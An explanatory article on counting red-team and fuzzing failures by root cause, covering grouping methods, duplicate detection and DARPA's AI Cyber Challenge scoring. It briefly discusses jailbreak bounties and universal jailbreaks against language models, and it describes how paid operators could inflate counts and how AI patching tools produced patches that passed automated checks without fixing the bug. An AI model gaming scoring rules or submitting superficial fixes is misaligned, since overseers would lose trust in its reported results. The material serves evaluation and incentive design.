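# Counting red-team failures by root cause, and how to pay for them

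## How random parameter sweeps inflate a red team's count of failures

A red team is a group that attacks a system so that its owner can learn how it fails before an accident or a real attack. The name comes from military exercises, where the red team played the opponent. Red teams now look for holes in computer networks, inputs that crash software, traffic that makes a simulated car collide, and questions that draw harmful answers out of a chatbot. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a red team as people "paid or otherwise incentivized" to show a developer that they can evade its safeguards. Programs now do much of the same work, and the term covers them too.

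The sponsor is whoever sets the payout rule and pays the team. Some sponsors pay for each finding, which is one submitted failure together with the input that triggers it. Triggering a known defect again is much easier than finding a new one, so the team can change a few numbers in the input, trigger the old defect a second time and bill for it again. To refuse the second bill, the sponsor has to define when two failures are the same, which is most of the difficulty.

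### Why pay follows findings

A sponsor can check a finding by replaying the input and watching the system fail. Effort is harder to check, because a tester who searched hard for a week and found nothing submits the same empty report as one who did not search. Paying for findings also lets a sponsor invite strangers to search and owe nothing to those who find nothing.

Red teams that test AI systems can also have a conflict of interest. Two papers on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting) discuss it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, point out that a flaw can delay a release, so a red team that wants the release has a reason not to look too hard. They suggest tying part of the team's pay to the flaws it finds, with more money for bigger flaws, and they call incentives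 an open problem. Clymer and colleagues worry about testers who own shares in the developer or get bored. Their hypothetical developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for a high risk score. Through a bounty programme, it also pays members of the public, but only for harmful requests they get the model to fulfil.

Repeats are already a problem in that scheme. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards whatever the question, so a tester who finds one could use it to fulfil every request on the developer's list. Clymer and colleagues have the developer patch the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. They do this for realism, since a criminal would face the same patches, but it also limits how long a tester can earn money from one hole. Counting every fulfilled request suits their purpose, which is to find out how much help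 a criminal could get, but a sponsor who wants a list of things to repair needs a different count.

In practice, paying per finding is one of several ways sponsors reward red teams. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. They list twelve of the manual ones as offering money and two as offering other incentives. Pay ran from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals, and competitions offered prize money. Only some of these rewards depended on results. Automated red teams aren't paid, but many learn from a reward signal, and rewarding each successful attack encourages the same repetition as paying for each finding.

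### One defect, many findings

A parameter sweep runs a system many times under different settings, often random ones. Simulators have made sweeps much easier to run. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested robot arms that pick up objects and put them down, completing 30,000 simulated runs in under 14 hours on one workstation. One of the arms, which grips by suction, failed in 2,568 of its 10,000 random settings. All of these failures were "grasp misses", in which the gripper closes without touching the object. At $100 per finding, they would cost $256,800. However, a grasp miss describes an outcome, and more than one defect may cause it.

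The second stage of Kim's study concentrated on settings where an arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, to find where success turns into failure rather than to collect as many failures as possible. A red team paid per failure would instead choose settings where the arm nearly always fails, and would be paid for almost every run.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted their failures by cause in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*. They studied three deep-learning compilers, which translate neural networks into code for particular hardware. A fuzzer (a program that feeds software generated inputs until something breaks) wrote 10,000 test programs for each compiler. One author grouped the crash reports by the defect behind them, and another checked the groups. The three compilers produced 127, 276 and 49 reports, which came from 4, 2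 and 3 defects respectively. The most common defect in each compiler accounted for between 64.6% and 98.6% of its reports. The fuzzer deliberately varied its programs, but the same defects still recurred because programs that look quite different can reach the same faulty code.

People can run a sweep by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes crowdworkers hired to provoke a chatbot. Some of them reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y" with different values of X and Y. Fifty groups of people and twenty letters give a thousand prompts, with hardly any thought after the first. These workers were paid for completing tasks, whether or not the attack worked, so the habit can arise under any scheme that pays for something a template can multiply, even without a bounty on failures.

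### The warehouse robot

In a hypothetical example, a red team tests a warehouse robot in simulation under 1,000 random settings of ten parameters, including sun angle, floor wetness and the height of objects in the aisle. The robot fails in 300 runs. Sun glare on a sensor causes 270 of the failures, late braking on a wet floor causes 25, and a planner that ignores low objects causes 5. A rival team works more slowly and finds eight failures, each with a different cause. The sponsor could pay $100 per failure or $100 per distinct cause.

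| | Findings | Pay at $100 per finding | Pay at $100 per cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 270 | $27,000 | $100 |
| Late braking on a wet floor | 25 | $2,500 | $100 |
| Planner ignores low objects | 5 | $500 | $100 |
| **First team, total** | **300** | **$30,000** | **$300** |
| **Rival, eight causes** | **8** | **$800** | **$800** |

If teams are paid per finding, the first team earns more than 37 times as much as the rival, though it found fewer than half as many causes. Once it has noticed the glare, it could earn even more by fixing the sun low in the sky and running the sweep again, because perhaps nearly all of the 1,000 runs would then fail.

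Feng and colleagues use a measure from ecology to show how lopsided such a count is. They square the total number of reports, then divide by the sum of the squared report counts for each defect. This gives the "effective number" of defects, the number of equally common defects that would produce the same concentration. For the first team it is 300² / (270² + 25² + 5²), or 90,000 / 73,550, which is about 1.2. The rival's is 8. Two findings picked at random from the first team's 300 have an 82% chance of sharing a cause.

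Repeated failures can still be useful. If the random settings match the conditions in a real warehouse, the sponsor can infer from 270 glare failures and 5 low-object failures that glare will stop the robot far more often. Long runs of repeats also suggest that little remains to be found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, so that a developer knows when to stop testing. In its basic form, the method needs test inputs drawn from the same mix as real use. A team that picks its ranges to produce failures doesn't meet that requirement, which makes the limit unreliable unless the sponsor can correct for the difference. Even where the frequencies are sound, $27,000 is a lot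 to pay to learn how often one defect causes a failure.

### Splitting and merging

The root cause of a finding is the defect whose repair would stop the failure. Two findings with the same root cause are duplicates, so the first glare failure in the sweep has 269 duplicates. Parameter spam is a large number of findings made by varying parameters around one root cause, whether or not the team meant to pad its bill. The idea of a cause is slightly imprecise. Replacing the robot's entire navigation system might stop all 300 failures, but nobody would call the whole system one defect. The fix test therefore counts two findings as duplicates only if one *reasonable* repair stops both.

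When the findings arrive, the sponsor usually does not know their causes. It has logs and videos, and a rule for sorting the findings into clusters, each counted as one failure. A perfect rule would sort the first team's findings into clusters of 270, 25 and 5. A splitting error occurs when findings with the same root cause are put in several clusters, which inflates the total. A merging error occurs when findings with different root causes are put in one cluster, which hides distinct failures.

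Suppose the sponsor sorts the findings by whether the robot braked before it hit something. The wet-floor failures all show late braking and form a cluster of 25. A robot blinded by glare does not brake, and neither does one whose planner ignores the object ahead, so the other 275 failures form a single cluster. The team earns $200, and spam no longer pays. But the five low-object failures are now in a cluster that is 98% glare failures, and an engineer who opens one of the 275 at random has less than a 2% chance of picking one of them. If a low object can be a kneeling worker, the sponsor needed to see those five most.

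The sponsor might add detail to the rule, such as the speed at impact in five bands. Glare failures happen at every speed, so the big cluster breaks into five. If the wet-floor failures also spread over all five bands, there are ten clusters and a bill of $1,000, which is more than the rival can earn for eight real causes. The low-object failures are still mixed in with glare failures at the same speeds, so the rule splits single causes and merges different ones. Finer rules generally split more and merge less, but the extra detail helps only where it corresponds to differences in cause.

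In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) searched for crashes by two simulated self-driving controllers. Their first filter compared the positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps before a crash, and it left about 200 "unique" failures for each controller. They then described each crash as a sequence of events, such as a car cutting in and then braking, and grouped similar sequences, which reduced the 200 to about 12. They explain that the first method can treat two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions as separate failures, which is a splitting error. However, the 12 are traffic patterns, and the researchers tuned the grouping to match about 100 crashes they had labelled by hand. They did not repair the controllers to see which crashes stopped, so one pattern could still cover two defects.

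Splitting one defect into several findings wastes money and report readers' time. Merging different defects into one finding is worse because it can leave a defect in the product unnoticed. It also weakens the search, because a team that has already been paid for the "did not brake" cluster gains nothing by explaining that five of its failures have different causes.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to group findings by root cause and pay once per group. The result then depends on the rule for deciding whether two failures are the same. Li and colleagues, who face the same choice when they decide whether a failure is new, describe several possible rules. The developer can fix a list of failure types in advance and count a failure as new if its type has not come up, count it as new if the repairs already in place would not deal with it, or measure how similar it is to earlier failures. Software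 testers often use a signature that is quick to compute, such as the list of functions that were running at the moment of a crash. With a perfect rule, the first team in the warehouse earns $300.

A sponsor can also pay less for each successive repeat. If the first finding of a cause earns $100 and each further one earns half as much as the one before, no cause can earn more than $200 in total, and the first team's 300 findings earn about $594. Where many teams compete, the sponsor may instead set aside a sum for each defect and divide it among those who report it, so each share shrinks as more reports come in. A team can exploit this kind of rule with a Sybil submission, which means sending in the same finding under several names to collect several shares.

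The remaining remedy is for the sponsor to pay more for findings with a higher novelty score, which measures how far a finding is from earlier ones under a chosen distance measure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty as distance from known starting prompts and published attack patterns, and reports it alongside a separate count of unique, confirmed vulnerabilities. Automated red teams can also use such a score directly as a reward. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) names several methods that do something like this, including curiosity-driven red teaming, which adds a novelty objective to the attacker's training, and a method by Beutel and colleagues that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. In the warehouse, the second glare failure would score low if distance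 were based on the robot's behavior, but could score high if it were based on the ten parameters.

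## Grouping software crashes by stack trace and by cause

Fuzzers were producing large numbers of near-identical failures long before people began red-teaming chatbots. A typical fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes some bytes at random, runs the target program on the result and checks whether it crashes. If a changed input makes the program do something new, the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. A single run can include millions of tests.

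Many of the crashes repeat because a bug usually depends on only a small part of the input. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, give the example of a buffer overrun, where a program copies data into a space too small to hold it. Any input that is too long will probably crash the program, whatever it contains. One bug can also cause crashes in many parts of the code. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes an overflow in a heat press's software that does this by corrupting different variables on different runs. People also miss bugs because there are so many crashes. The team behind an earlier fuzzer had reported two bugs in a door lock's software, and the FirmReBugger researchers found a third when they went through that fuzzer's crashes again.

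### Three crashes, two bugs

A small program, adapted from one in Klees and colleagues' paper, shows how the main grouping rules work. Its function `format` has a bug that sometimes replaces a piece of text with a null pointer, an address that leads nowhere. `format` hands the pointer to `prepare`, which hands it to `output`, which tries to read the text and crashes. Another function, `trim`, has a separate bug with the same effect. A fuzzer finds three crashing inputs, which take these routes through the program:

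- Crash 1: `main`, `menu`, `format`, `prepare`, `output`
- Crash 2: `main`, `search`, `format`, `prepare`, `output`
- Crash 3: `main`, `menu`, `trim`, `prepare`, `output`

Crashes 1 and 2 are duplicates, and crash 3 is a different bug.

**Stack hashing** uses the call stack, the list of functions still running when the program crashed. It turns the most recent few, usually three to five, into a short code that is quick to compare. With three functions, crashes 1 and 2 both give `output`, `prepare`, `format`, while crash 3 has `trim` in third place, so the grouping is right. With two functions, all three crashes get the same code, which is a merging error. With four, the signatures of crashes 1 and 2 differ because they include `menu` and `search`, so the first bug is split in two. The best number depends on how many calls separate the bug from the crash, which nobody knows until someone has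 diagnosed the bug.

**Coverage-based uniqueness** is the rule built into AFL, a widely used fuzzer. AFL records which jumps the program makes from one block of code to the next. It counts a crash as unique if it includes a jump that no earlier crash made, or lacks a jump that every earlier crash made. AFL counts crash 2 as unique because it is the first to go through `search`, and crash 3 because it is the first to go through `trim`. An input that opened a help page before running into the `format` bug would count as well. The rule can also merge different bugs. If `output` had its own bug that crashed the program along exactly the same route as crash 1, AFL would discard the crash as a repeat.

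**Trial repair** changes the program and runs the inputs again. If someone repairs `format`, crashes 1 and 2 stop and crash 3 does not. This directly applies the fix test, but it needs a repair, and a sponsor who has to pay this week may not have one. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) describes a tool that generates rough temporary repairs automatically. For a null pointer, the tool runs the crashing input in a debugger, finds the line that crashed, and works backwards until it finds a variable that is null. It inserts a check just before the line that uses the variable, which ends the program cleanly if the variable is null. It then confirms that the original crash is gone and tries the other inputs on the patched program. For a buffer overflow, it looks back through the program's calls to risky copying functions and cuts each copy to one byte until the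 crash stops. Making and checking a repair took 18 seconds on average.

In the example program, the tool would put its check in `output`, where the null pointer causes the crash. That check stops all three crashes, so the tool would count the two bugs as one.

| Rule | Clusters formed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stack hash, 2 functions | {1, 2, 3} | Merges two bugs |
| Stack hash, 3 functions | {1, 2}, {3} | None |
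| Stack hash, 4 functions | {1}, {2}, {3} | Splits one bug |
| AFL coverage | {1}, {2}, {3} | Splits one bug |
| Temporary check in `output` | {1, 2, 3} | Merges two bugs |
| Real repair in `format` | {1, 2}, {3} | None |

### How far the counts were off

To measure these errors on real software, Klees and colleagues fuzzed cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiler-generated function names readable. In repeated 24-hour runs, AFL and a variant called AFLFast produced 57,142 crashing inputs that counted as unique under AFL's rule. The researchers built 812 versions of the program from its later development history and ran every input on every version to find which change stopped each crash. They inspected those changes by hand and split one that combined several repairs. Nine repairs accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

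The coverage rule had therefore overcounted the bugs by a factor of more than 6,300. Stack hashes of three functions did much better, but still produced 595 hashes for the nine bugs, or 66 times too many. These totals pool all the runs, whereas AFL checks for repeats only within a run, so the overcount would be smaller for a sponsor who bought a single run. For a single run, the researchers roughly estimate 46 stack hashes for a bug with some 500 "unique" crashes.

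The errors also varied enormously from bug to bug:

| Bug | "Unique" crashes by coverage | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A sponsor paying $100 per stack hash would pay $36,200 for bug B and $100 for bug H, a difference unrelated to how serious the bugs are. It might pay nothing for bug G, because both of G's hashes also belong to other bugs' crashes. If those crashes had come in first, the sponsor would have discarded the only two signs that G existed. About 16% of all hashes were shared in this way. In five cases, a run triggered a bug exactly once, and the hash of that one crash matched another bug's.

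Counting "unique" crashes could also mislead a sponsor choosing between contractors. AFLFast found far more of them than AFL, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more actual bugs, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

Klees and colleagues studied only one program this closely, and they leave open whether others behave the same way. The results of van Tonder and colleagues suggest that the overcounting is general, though its size depends on the fuzzer. They took 21 bugs in six programs, mutated a crashing input for each to get many variants, and gave the variants to three fuzzers to sort. AFL let through 754 duplicates, and Honggfuzz, which hashes seven functions, let through 1,037. BFF let through 41 when it used five functions and only 5 when it used one. Using one function would merge any two bugs that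 crash in the same function, but the sample happened to contain no such pair, so these counts don't show that one function is the best choice.

The temporary repairs left one or two duplicates per fuzzer. They matched the developers' real repairs exactly for 19 of the 21 bugs, and none stopped a crash caused by another bug in the sample. However, the sample contained only null-pointer bugs and buffer overflows, and only two of the programs had several bugs that could have been merged.

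Criticism of signatures has only partly changed practice. Hicks (2020), in *Fuzzing and how to evaluate it*, found that 14 of 15 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2020 based at least some results on known bugs, but 10 still reported "unique crashes". *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) calls a count of distinct error types and stack traces the field's standard measure, and checks its own results against a second set of programs with planted bugs. Trial repair has come into use where software already writes the repairs. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs bugs as fuzzers find them, tests each new crash against its existing patches and drops the crash if one of them stops it.

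### Shortening the crash first

Much of what a program does before it crashes has nothing to do with the bug. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) removes as much of this unrelated behavior as possible before comparing crashes. The tool first discards some of the inputs that have identical call stacks and trims unneeded bytes from the rest. Then it runs a fuzzer that favors inputs that run less code and still crash the program, whereas an ordinary fuzzer favors inputs that reach more code. After about 15 minutes per input, it keeps the simplest version that crashes in the same place as the original.

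Igor then turns each shortened run into a graph, with blocks of code as points and jumps between them as lines. It scores how similar each pair of graphs is. A loop looks much the same in the graph whether it ran twice or a thousand times. Since nobody knows in advance how many bugs there are, Igor tries every number of clusters from 2 to 16 and keeps the grouping whose clusters are tightest and furthest apart.

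In the example program, this process might shorten crash 2 until it took the `menu` route and matched crash 1. It could also turn crash 3 into a `format` crash by accident, because both bugs crash in `output`. Jiang and colleagues checked more than 5,500 shortened inputs for such accidents and found none.

In tests, Igor grouped 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs in ten programs into 48 clusters. It did worst on xmllint, which checks XML files, splitting 8 bugs into 14 clusters, and into 18 when it had twice as long to shorten the inputs. Even so, grouping by complete call stack would have done much worse there, since the 1,581 sampled inputs had 901 different stacks. More recently, Herter (2025), in *GPTrace*, used a language model to turn stack traces and other crash data into lists of numbers and clustered those. He reports that this grouped crashes better than hand-written stack comparisons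 and some more elaborate methods.

Igor's merging errors affect rare bugs. When the researchers left only three inputs for one bug in an image tool, Igor put them in another bug's cluster. They fixed this by mutating rare crashes until there were at least 50 of each, and Igor then gave the bug its own cluster. The sponsor may likewise need to create duplicates of a rare finding to see that it isn't a duplicate of another finding.

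One of their cases shows how much the fix test depends on what counts as a reasonable repair. A font program had six similar functions, all missing the same length check. The first patch only partly fixed five of them. A second patch addressed the sixth ten days later, and a third completed the repair. The public record lists three vulnerabilities, while Igor put the crashes in one cluster. Jiang and colleagues reasonably accept Igor's grouping, since a careful developer could have made the whole repair at once. But a red team that had billed for three failures could cite the three official patches as justification.

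### Ten million reports on the Linux kernel

Google's Syzbot continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel. It produced over 10 million crash reports in about three years, and *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 bugs have been fixed through it. Syzbot groups reports by the type of crash and the function where it happened, much like a stack hash that covers only one function.

Mu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, checked this grouping on every bug fixed between September 2017 and November 2020. Syzbot had sorted 3.24 million crash reports into 2,526 supposed bugs. The researchers counted entries closed by the same patch as one bug, which left 1,686. Syzbot's count was therefore about 50% too high, and 47.1% of its entries shared a bug with at least one other. This error is small compared with the ones in cxxfilt, perhaps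 because a signature made up of a single function is so coarse.

Five kernel specialists then spent about 2,400 hours on a sample of the split bugs and reproduced 109 of them. In about half, different inputs had reached the faulty code by different routes or in different circumstances. Thread timing and memory layout were each a factor in 18 bugs. The remaining causes were differences in the test setup: the kernel version, which error-detecting tools were switched on, and whether the compiler had folded one function into another.

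Splitting reports of the same bug wasted time and, in one case, also led to a wrong fix. The kernel was using memory after releasing it, but the first report looked like a read past the end of a buffer. Developers limited the size of the output, which did not address the cause, and realized their mistake only after connecting that report with another. A sponsor who refuses to pay for duplicates should probably still keep them, since they may show what the bug really is.

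Mu and colleagues worry less about merging. They mention an entry that covered memory leaks in several drivers, but they argue that Syzbot would not lose the other leaks, because it keeps fuzzing after a repair. If the same kind of crash comes back, developers know that a bug remains. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people find and fix kernel bugs, is more pessimistic and says that a wrongly merged report hides a distinct bug. The survey's view fits a red team on a short contract better. The median kernel bug stayed open for 70 days, and by then a hired team may have left, with nobody to trigger the second bug after the first repair.

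The researchers also built a tool that tries to remove the differences between two reports, for example by running one report's input on the other's kernel. It found 79.8% of the duplicate pairs in a test set and wrongly matched 10 pairs out of 79,083. A method that compares call stacks found 50.8% and wrongly matched 829. All 10 of the tool's wrong matches came from the part that judges how similar two inputs are. Mu and colleagues advise using that part only to suggest duplicates to a person.

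### Measuring redundancy

Once someone has sorted reports by cause, a sponsor can measure how repetitive they are by the average number of reports per defect, but this average can understate the repetition that developers see. In TVM, one of the deep-learning compilers that Feng and colleagues tested, four defects produced 82, 23, 19 and 3 reports, an average of 31.8. A developer who opens one of these reports at random will most likely open one of the 82 that share a single defect.

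Feng and colleagues therefore average over reports instead of defects. For each report they count how many reports share its root cause, including itself, and take the mean. If defect *d* has *b_d* reports and there are *B* in total, the measure is

R = (sum of *b_d*²) / *B*

For TVM this is (82² + 23² + 19² + 3²) / 127, or 60.0. They also calculate the chance that two different reports, picked at random, share a cause:

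C = (R − 1) / (*B* − 1)

C is 46.8% for TVM and 67.7% for PyTorch Inductor. R is higher for TVM than for PyTorch Inductor, where it is only 33.5, because R grows with the number of reports and PyTorch Inductor had just 49.

For the first team in the warehouse example, R is (270² + 25² + 5²) / 300, or about 245, while the plain average is 100 per cause. If the team ran the same sweep twice and got the same proportions, R would double to about 490 but C would stay at 82%. C is therefore better for comparing teams that submit different amounts.

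Both measures are only as accurate as the grouping used to calculate them. If a signature splits the glare failures into five equal clusters of 54, R falls to about 51 and C to 17%, though the robot and the failures haven't changed. A sponsor who calculated redundancy from stack hashes would be most reassured where the hashes had split failures with the same cause into the most clusters.

Feng and colleagues also built a fuzzer, Reprise, that avoids triggering known defects again. A person writes down the conditions that trigger each defect, and the fuzzer changes any part of a new test program that would meet them. Across 10,000 programs, this cut TVM's crash reports from 254 to 25. The result comes from a single run and covers only the defects they had written patterns for. Still, it suggests that operators can make fuzzers avoid much of the repetition, though an operator paid for each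 crash would have a reason not to.

### What a paid operator could do

Under stack hashing, an operator gains most by finding a bug in a function that many other functions call, then reaching it from as many of them as possible. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test that scores language models on the bugs they find, openly allows this. Its signature is the type of fault plus up to three function names, so one defect counts several times if different call paths change those names. The test requires a crash to give the same signature three times in a row, which filters out random variation but doesn't stop an operator from deliberately using different call paths.

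With some bugs, the input can change the signature used to group the crash. For example, a buffer overflow can overwrite the call stack, and Honggfuzz sometimes treated the overwritten data as evidence of a new bug. In van Tonder and colleagues' experiment, it reported 770 duplicates of a single overflow in a networking tool. An operator who noticed this could inflate the bug count by changing the bytes that overflow the buffer.

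Grouping by coverage is even easier to exploit, because AFL has a mode that takes a crashing input and looks for other routes to a crash. Van Tonder and colleagues used it for two hours per bug to make their variants. At $100 per "unique" crash, the 754 duplicates that AFL counted as unique would have cost a sponsor $75,400, compared with $2,100 for the 21 real bugs. Under Syzbot's rule, an operator who controlled the test setup could run one input on several kernel versions, or with different error detectors, and get a new entry whenever the crash looked different. The sponsor can prevent this by rerunning every finding on a fixed setup, but the operator could still vary the input.

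Igor would remove many of these detours, but it compares all submissions with one another. A team that submits a great many crashes could therefore affect how Igor groups a rival's rare bug, unless the sponsor first adds more examples of the rare crashes.

Trial repair gives the operator fewer ways to inflate the count. One is to look for inputs that get around a narrow patch. In van Tonder and colleagues' test, seven crashes survived the temporary repairs because the same bug crashed the program somewhere else. Another is to trigger two known bugs with one input, so that neither repair stops the crash on its own. Applying all the known repairs together before the rerun would counter this.

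The sponsor can cheat too, by using broader patches so that it has fewer bugs to pay for. Van Tonder and colleagues point out the extreme case, a patch that makes the program exit as soon as it starts, which would stop every crash and so count every bug as the same one. A team paid by trial repair would want some say over the patches, or at least a rule that the patched program must still do its job.

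## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: one payment per vulnerability

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made trial repair part of the payout rule for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to write programs that find and repair security holes without human help. Seven teams reached the final in the summer of 2025. The fullest account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organizers and members of the winning team. The seven systems worked for 142.7 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 open-source projects, including curl and Wireshark. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, and the systems could also score with real ones already in the code. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, the top three prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

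On each task, a system could earn up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that reliably crashes the program, and up to 6 for a patch. It could earn 1 point for judging whether a bug report from another tool was correct. It could also submit a bundle, which states that particular proofs, patches or reports concern the same vulnerability. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and a wrong one lost as many points as it would have earned if correct. The value of proofs, patches and judgments fell steadily to half by the task's deadline.

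### Defining a vulnerability after the round

The organizers knew which vulnerabilities they had planted but couldn't list in advance everything the systems might find, so DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability by the proofs that trigger it. After the round, the organizers pooled the proofs from all seven teams with their own and grouped those that triggered the same flaw. To do this, they compared crash signatures and tested which proofs stopped working once they applied the patches they had designed for the planted vulnerabilities.

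The guide gives an example with four teams, A to D:

| Vulnerability | Teams' proofs | Organizers' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1, B2, D1 | O1 |
| 2 | A2 | O2 |
| 3 | D2 | O3 |
| 4 | C1 | None |

Teams B and D each submitted two proofs, but B gets paid for one and D for both. Vulnerability 4 has no proof from the organizers, as would happen with a real bug that a system found by itself. The organizers would also have no ready-made patch for such a bug, so they would have to rely more on signatures and human review. Systems found 25 of these unplanted bugs in the final. Three were signed integer overflows in the same project, and whether to count them as three or one depends on this kind of judgment.

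Defining vulnerabilities afterwards let the organizers use everything the teams had found, but it made the payout harder to predict. DARPA published its grouping scripts. Even so, lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, wrote in *Two-year Recap* (2025) that the team was still not completely sure how the organizers identified duplicates.

### How narrow or broad a repair can be

The result of the fix test depends on which repairs count as reasonable. A patch that makes the program exit at startup would stop every finding, so accepting it would make all the bugs look the same. Accepting patches that each reject one exact input would make every finding unique.

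DARPA counted a patch as a repair only if it stopped every known proof of the vulnerability, including rivals' proofs that the team had never seen. This excluded very narrow patches. To exclude very broad ones, the organizers tested the program's normal functions and banned what they called "Superman" defenses. In their example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice, and a team "repairs" it by deleting every instruction that releases memory. When a team's patches overlapped, the organizers also preferred the one that repaired fewer vulnerabilities.

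Even with these limits, the definition is partly circular. A patch is complete if it stops every proof of a vulnerability, but which proofs belong to that vulnerability depends partly on the organizers' own patch. Suppose a program can reach a faulty function in two ways, and the organizers' patch adds a check to only one of them. Proofs that use the other route will still crash the program, so one vulnerability may be counted as two (a splitting error). If the organizers' patch instead rejects all large files, it may stop proofs of several unrelated bugs, which would then be counted as one. The organizers could also compare crash signatures in such cases, though these are sometimes wrong too.

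If the organizers wrongly put two bugs in one group, they would also fail patches that completely repair one bug, because those patches don't stop the proofs of the other. A team could try to exploit this by submitting a proof of a different bug whose crash resembles that of a bug its rivals have patched. For planted vulnerabilities, the organizers' own patches would probably expose the trick.

Even a patch that passes every automatic check can be a poor guide to the cause. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities to two AI patching tools, both running a model from early 2025, and had two reviewers check the results by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some limited how many times a loop could run without repairing the fault that made it run forever. Others protected the line that crashed but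 left the underlying bug in place. A sponsor who used patches like these to group findings could make both splitting and merging errors.

The 42-b3yond-6ug team reduced the risk of merging different bugs by testing patches in both directions. As lkmidas explains, the team's system treated two groups of crashes as duplicates if each group's patch stopped the other's crashes. One overly broad patch can't merge two bugs under this test, because the other bug's patch also has to be broad. However, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how the system sometimes wrote "super patches" that could repair two or more seemingly unrelated bugs. If two different bugs each received a patch that repaired both, they would pass the two-way test as duplicates.

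### What a duplicate cost

For each vulnerability, only a team's last proof scored. A proof was worth 2 × (1 − *t*/2) points, where *t* is the fraction of the task's time that had passed, so its value fell from 2 points at the start to 1 at the deadline. A late duplicate therefore replaced an earlier proof that was worth more.

This slightly penalized repetition without discouraging teams from submitting proofs that might be new. Suppose a team submits a proof at the start of a task and finds a similar one halfway through. If the second proof is a duplicate, submitting it lowers the team's score from 2 points to 1.5. If it shows a different vulnerability, the team gains 1.5 points. Counting only proof points, the team should submit it if the chance that the vulnerability is new is above 25%. At the deadline, the threshold is 50%.

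The total score for each task was then multiplied by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. Proofs that didn't reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, as did patches that repaired nothing. Duplicate proofs counted as neither, so they didn't affect *r*. If a team submitted two patches for the same vulnerability, the organizers chose one to score and counted the other as inaccurate.

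The rules had been much harsher a few months earlier. In the version that DARPA published in March 2025, duplicate proofs were inaccurate too, and the formula used a square instead of a fourth power. The June version, released 20 days before the final, changed both:

| Share of accurate submissions, *r* | Multiplier under the March rules | Multiplier under the June rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
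| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.8704 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.3439 |

Under the March rules, a system that submitted ten proofs of one vulnerability and nothing else would have had an *r* of 0.1 and lost 81% of its score on the task. Under the June rules, its *r* would have been 1, and its only loss would have come from the falling value of later proofs.

Under the new formula, a few mistakes barely lowered a system's score. Suppose a system has one good proof and one good patch on a task, worth a total of 8 points. Two wrong patches would reduce *r* to 0.5 and lose it half a point, while a correct patch for another vulnerability could earn it 6. Submitting two guesses would raise its expected score even if there was only an 8% chance that one of them was right. With eight wrong patches, however, *r* would fall to 0.2 and the system would lose about 3.3 of its 8 points.

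The multiplier also did not penalize wrong guesses by a system with no points on a task unless that system later scored. If it submitted 100 patches and one was right, it would still earn a small positive score, at most 0.24 points. DARPA also reserved the right to disqualify teams that exploited the scoring without addressing vulnerabilities.

### Duplicates as tests of a repair

DARPA treated duplicate proofs and duplicate patches differently because a second proof can show that a patch is incomplete, while a second patch for the same vulnerability usually just gives the developer more to read.

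In the guide's example, a patch for vulnerability 1 has to stop all five proofs. Suppose team A has seen only its own proof, A1, and writes a patch that blocks the route A1 takes. If B2 reaches the same faulty code by another route, the program still crashes and the patch fails. In the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA had judged each patch against a single proof, and only teams that had found a vulnerability themselves could submit a patch for it. In the final, the organizers also tested each team's patches against proofs that other teams had found.

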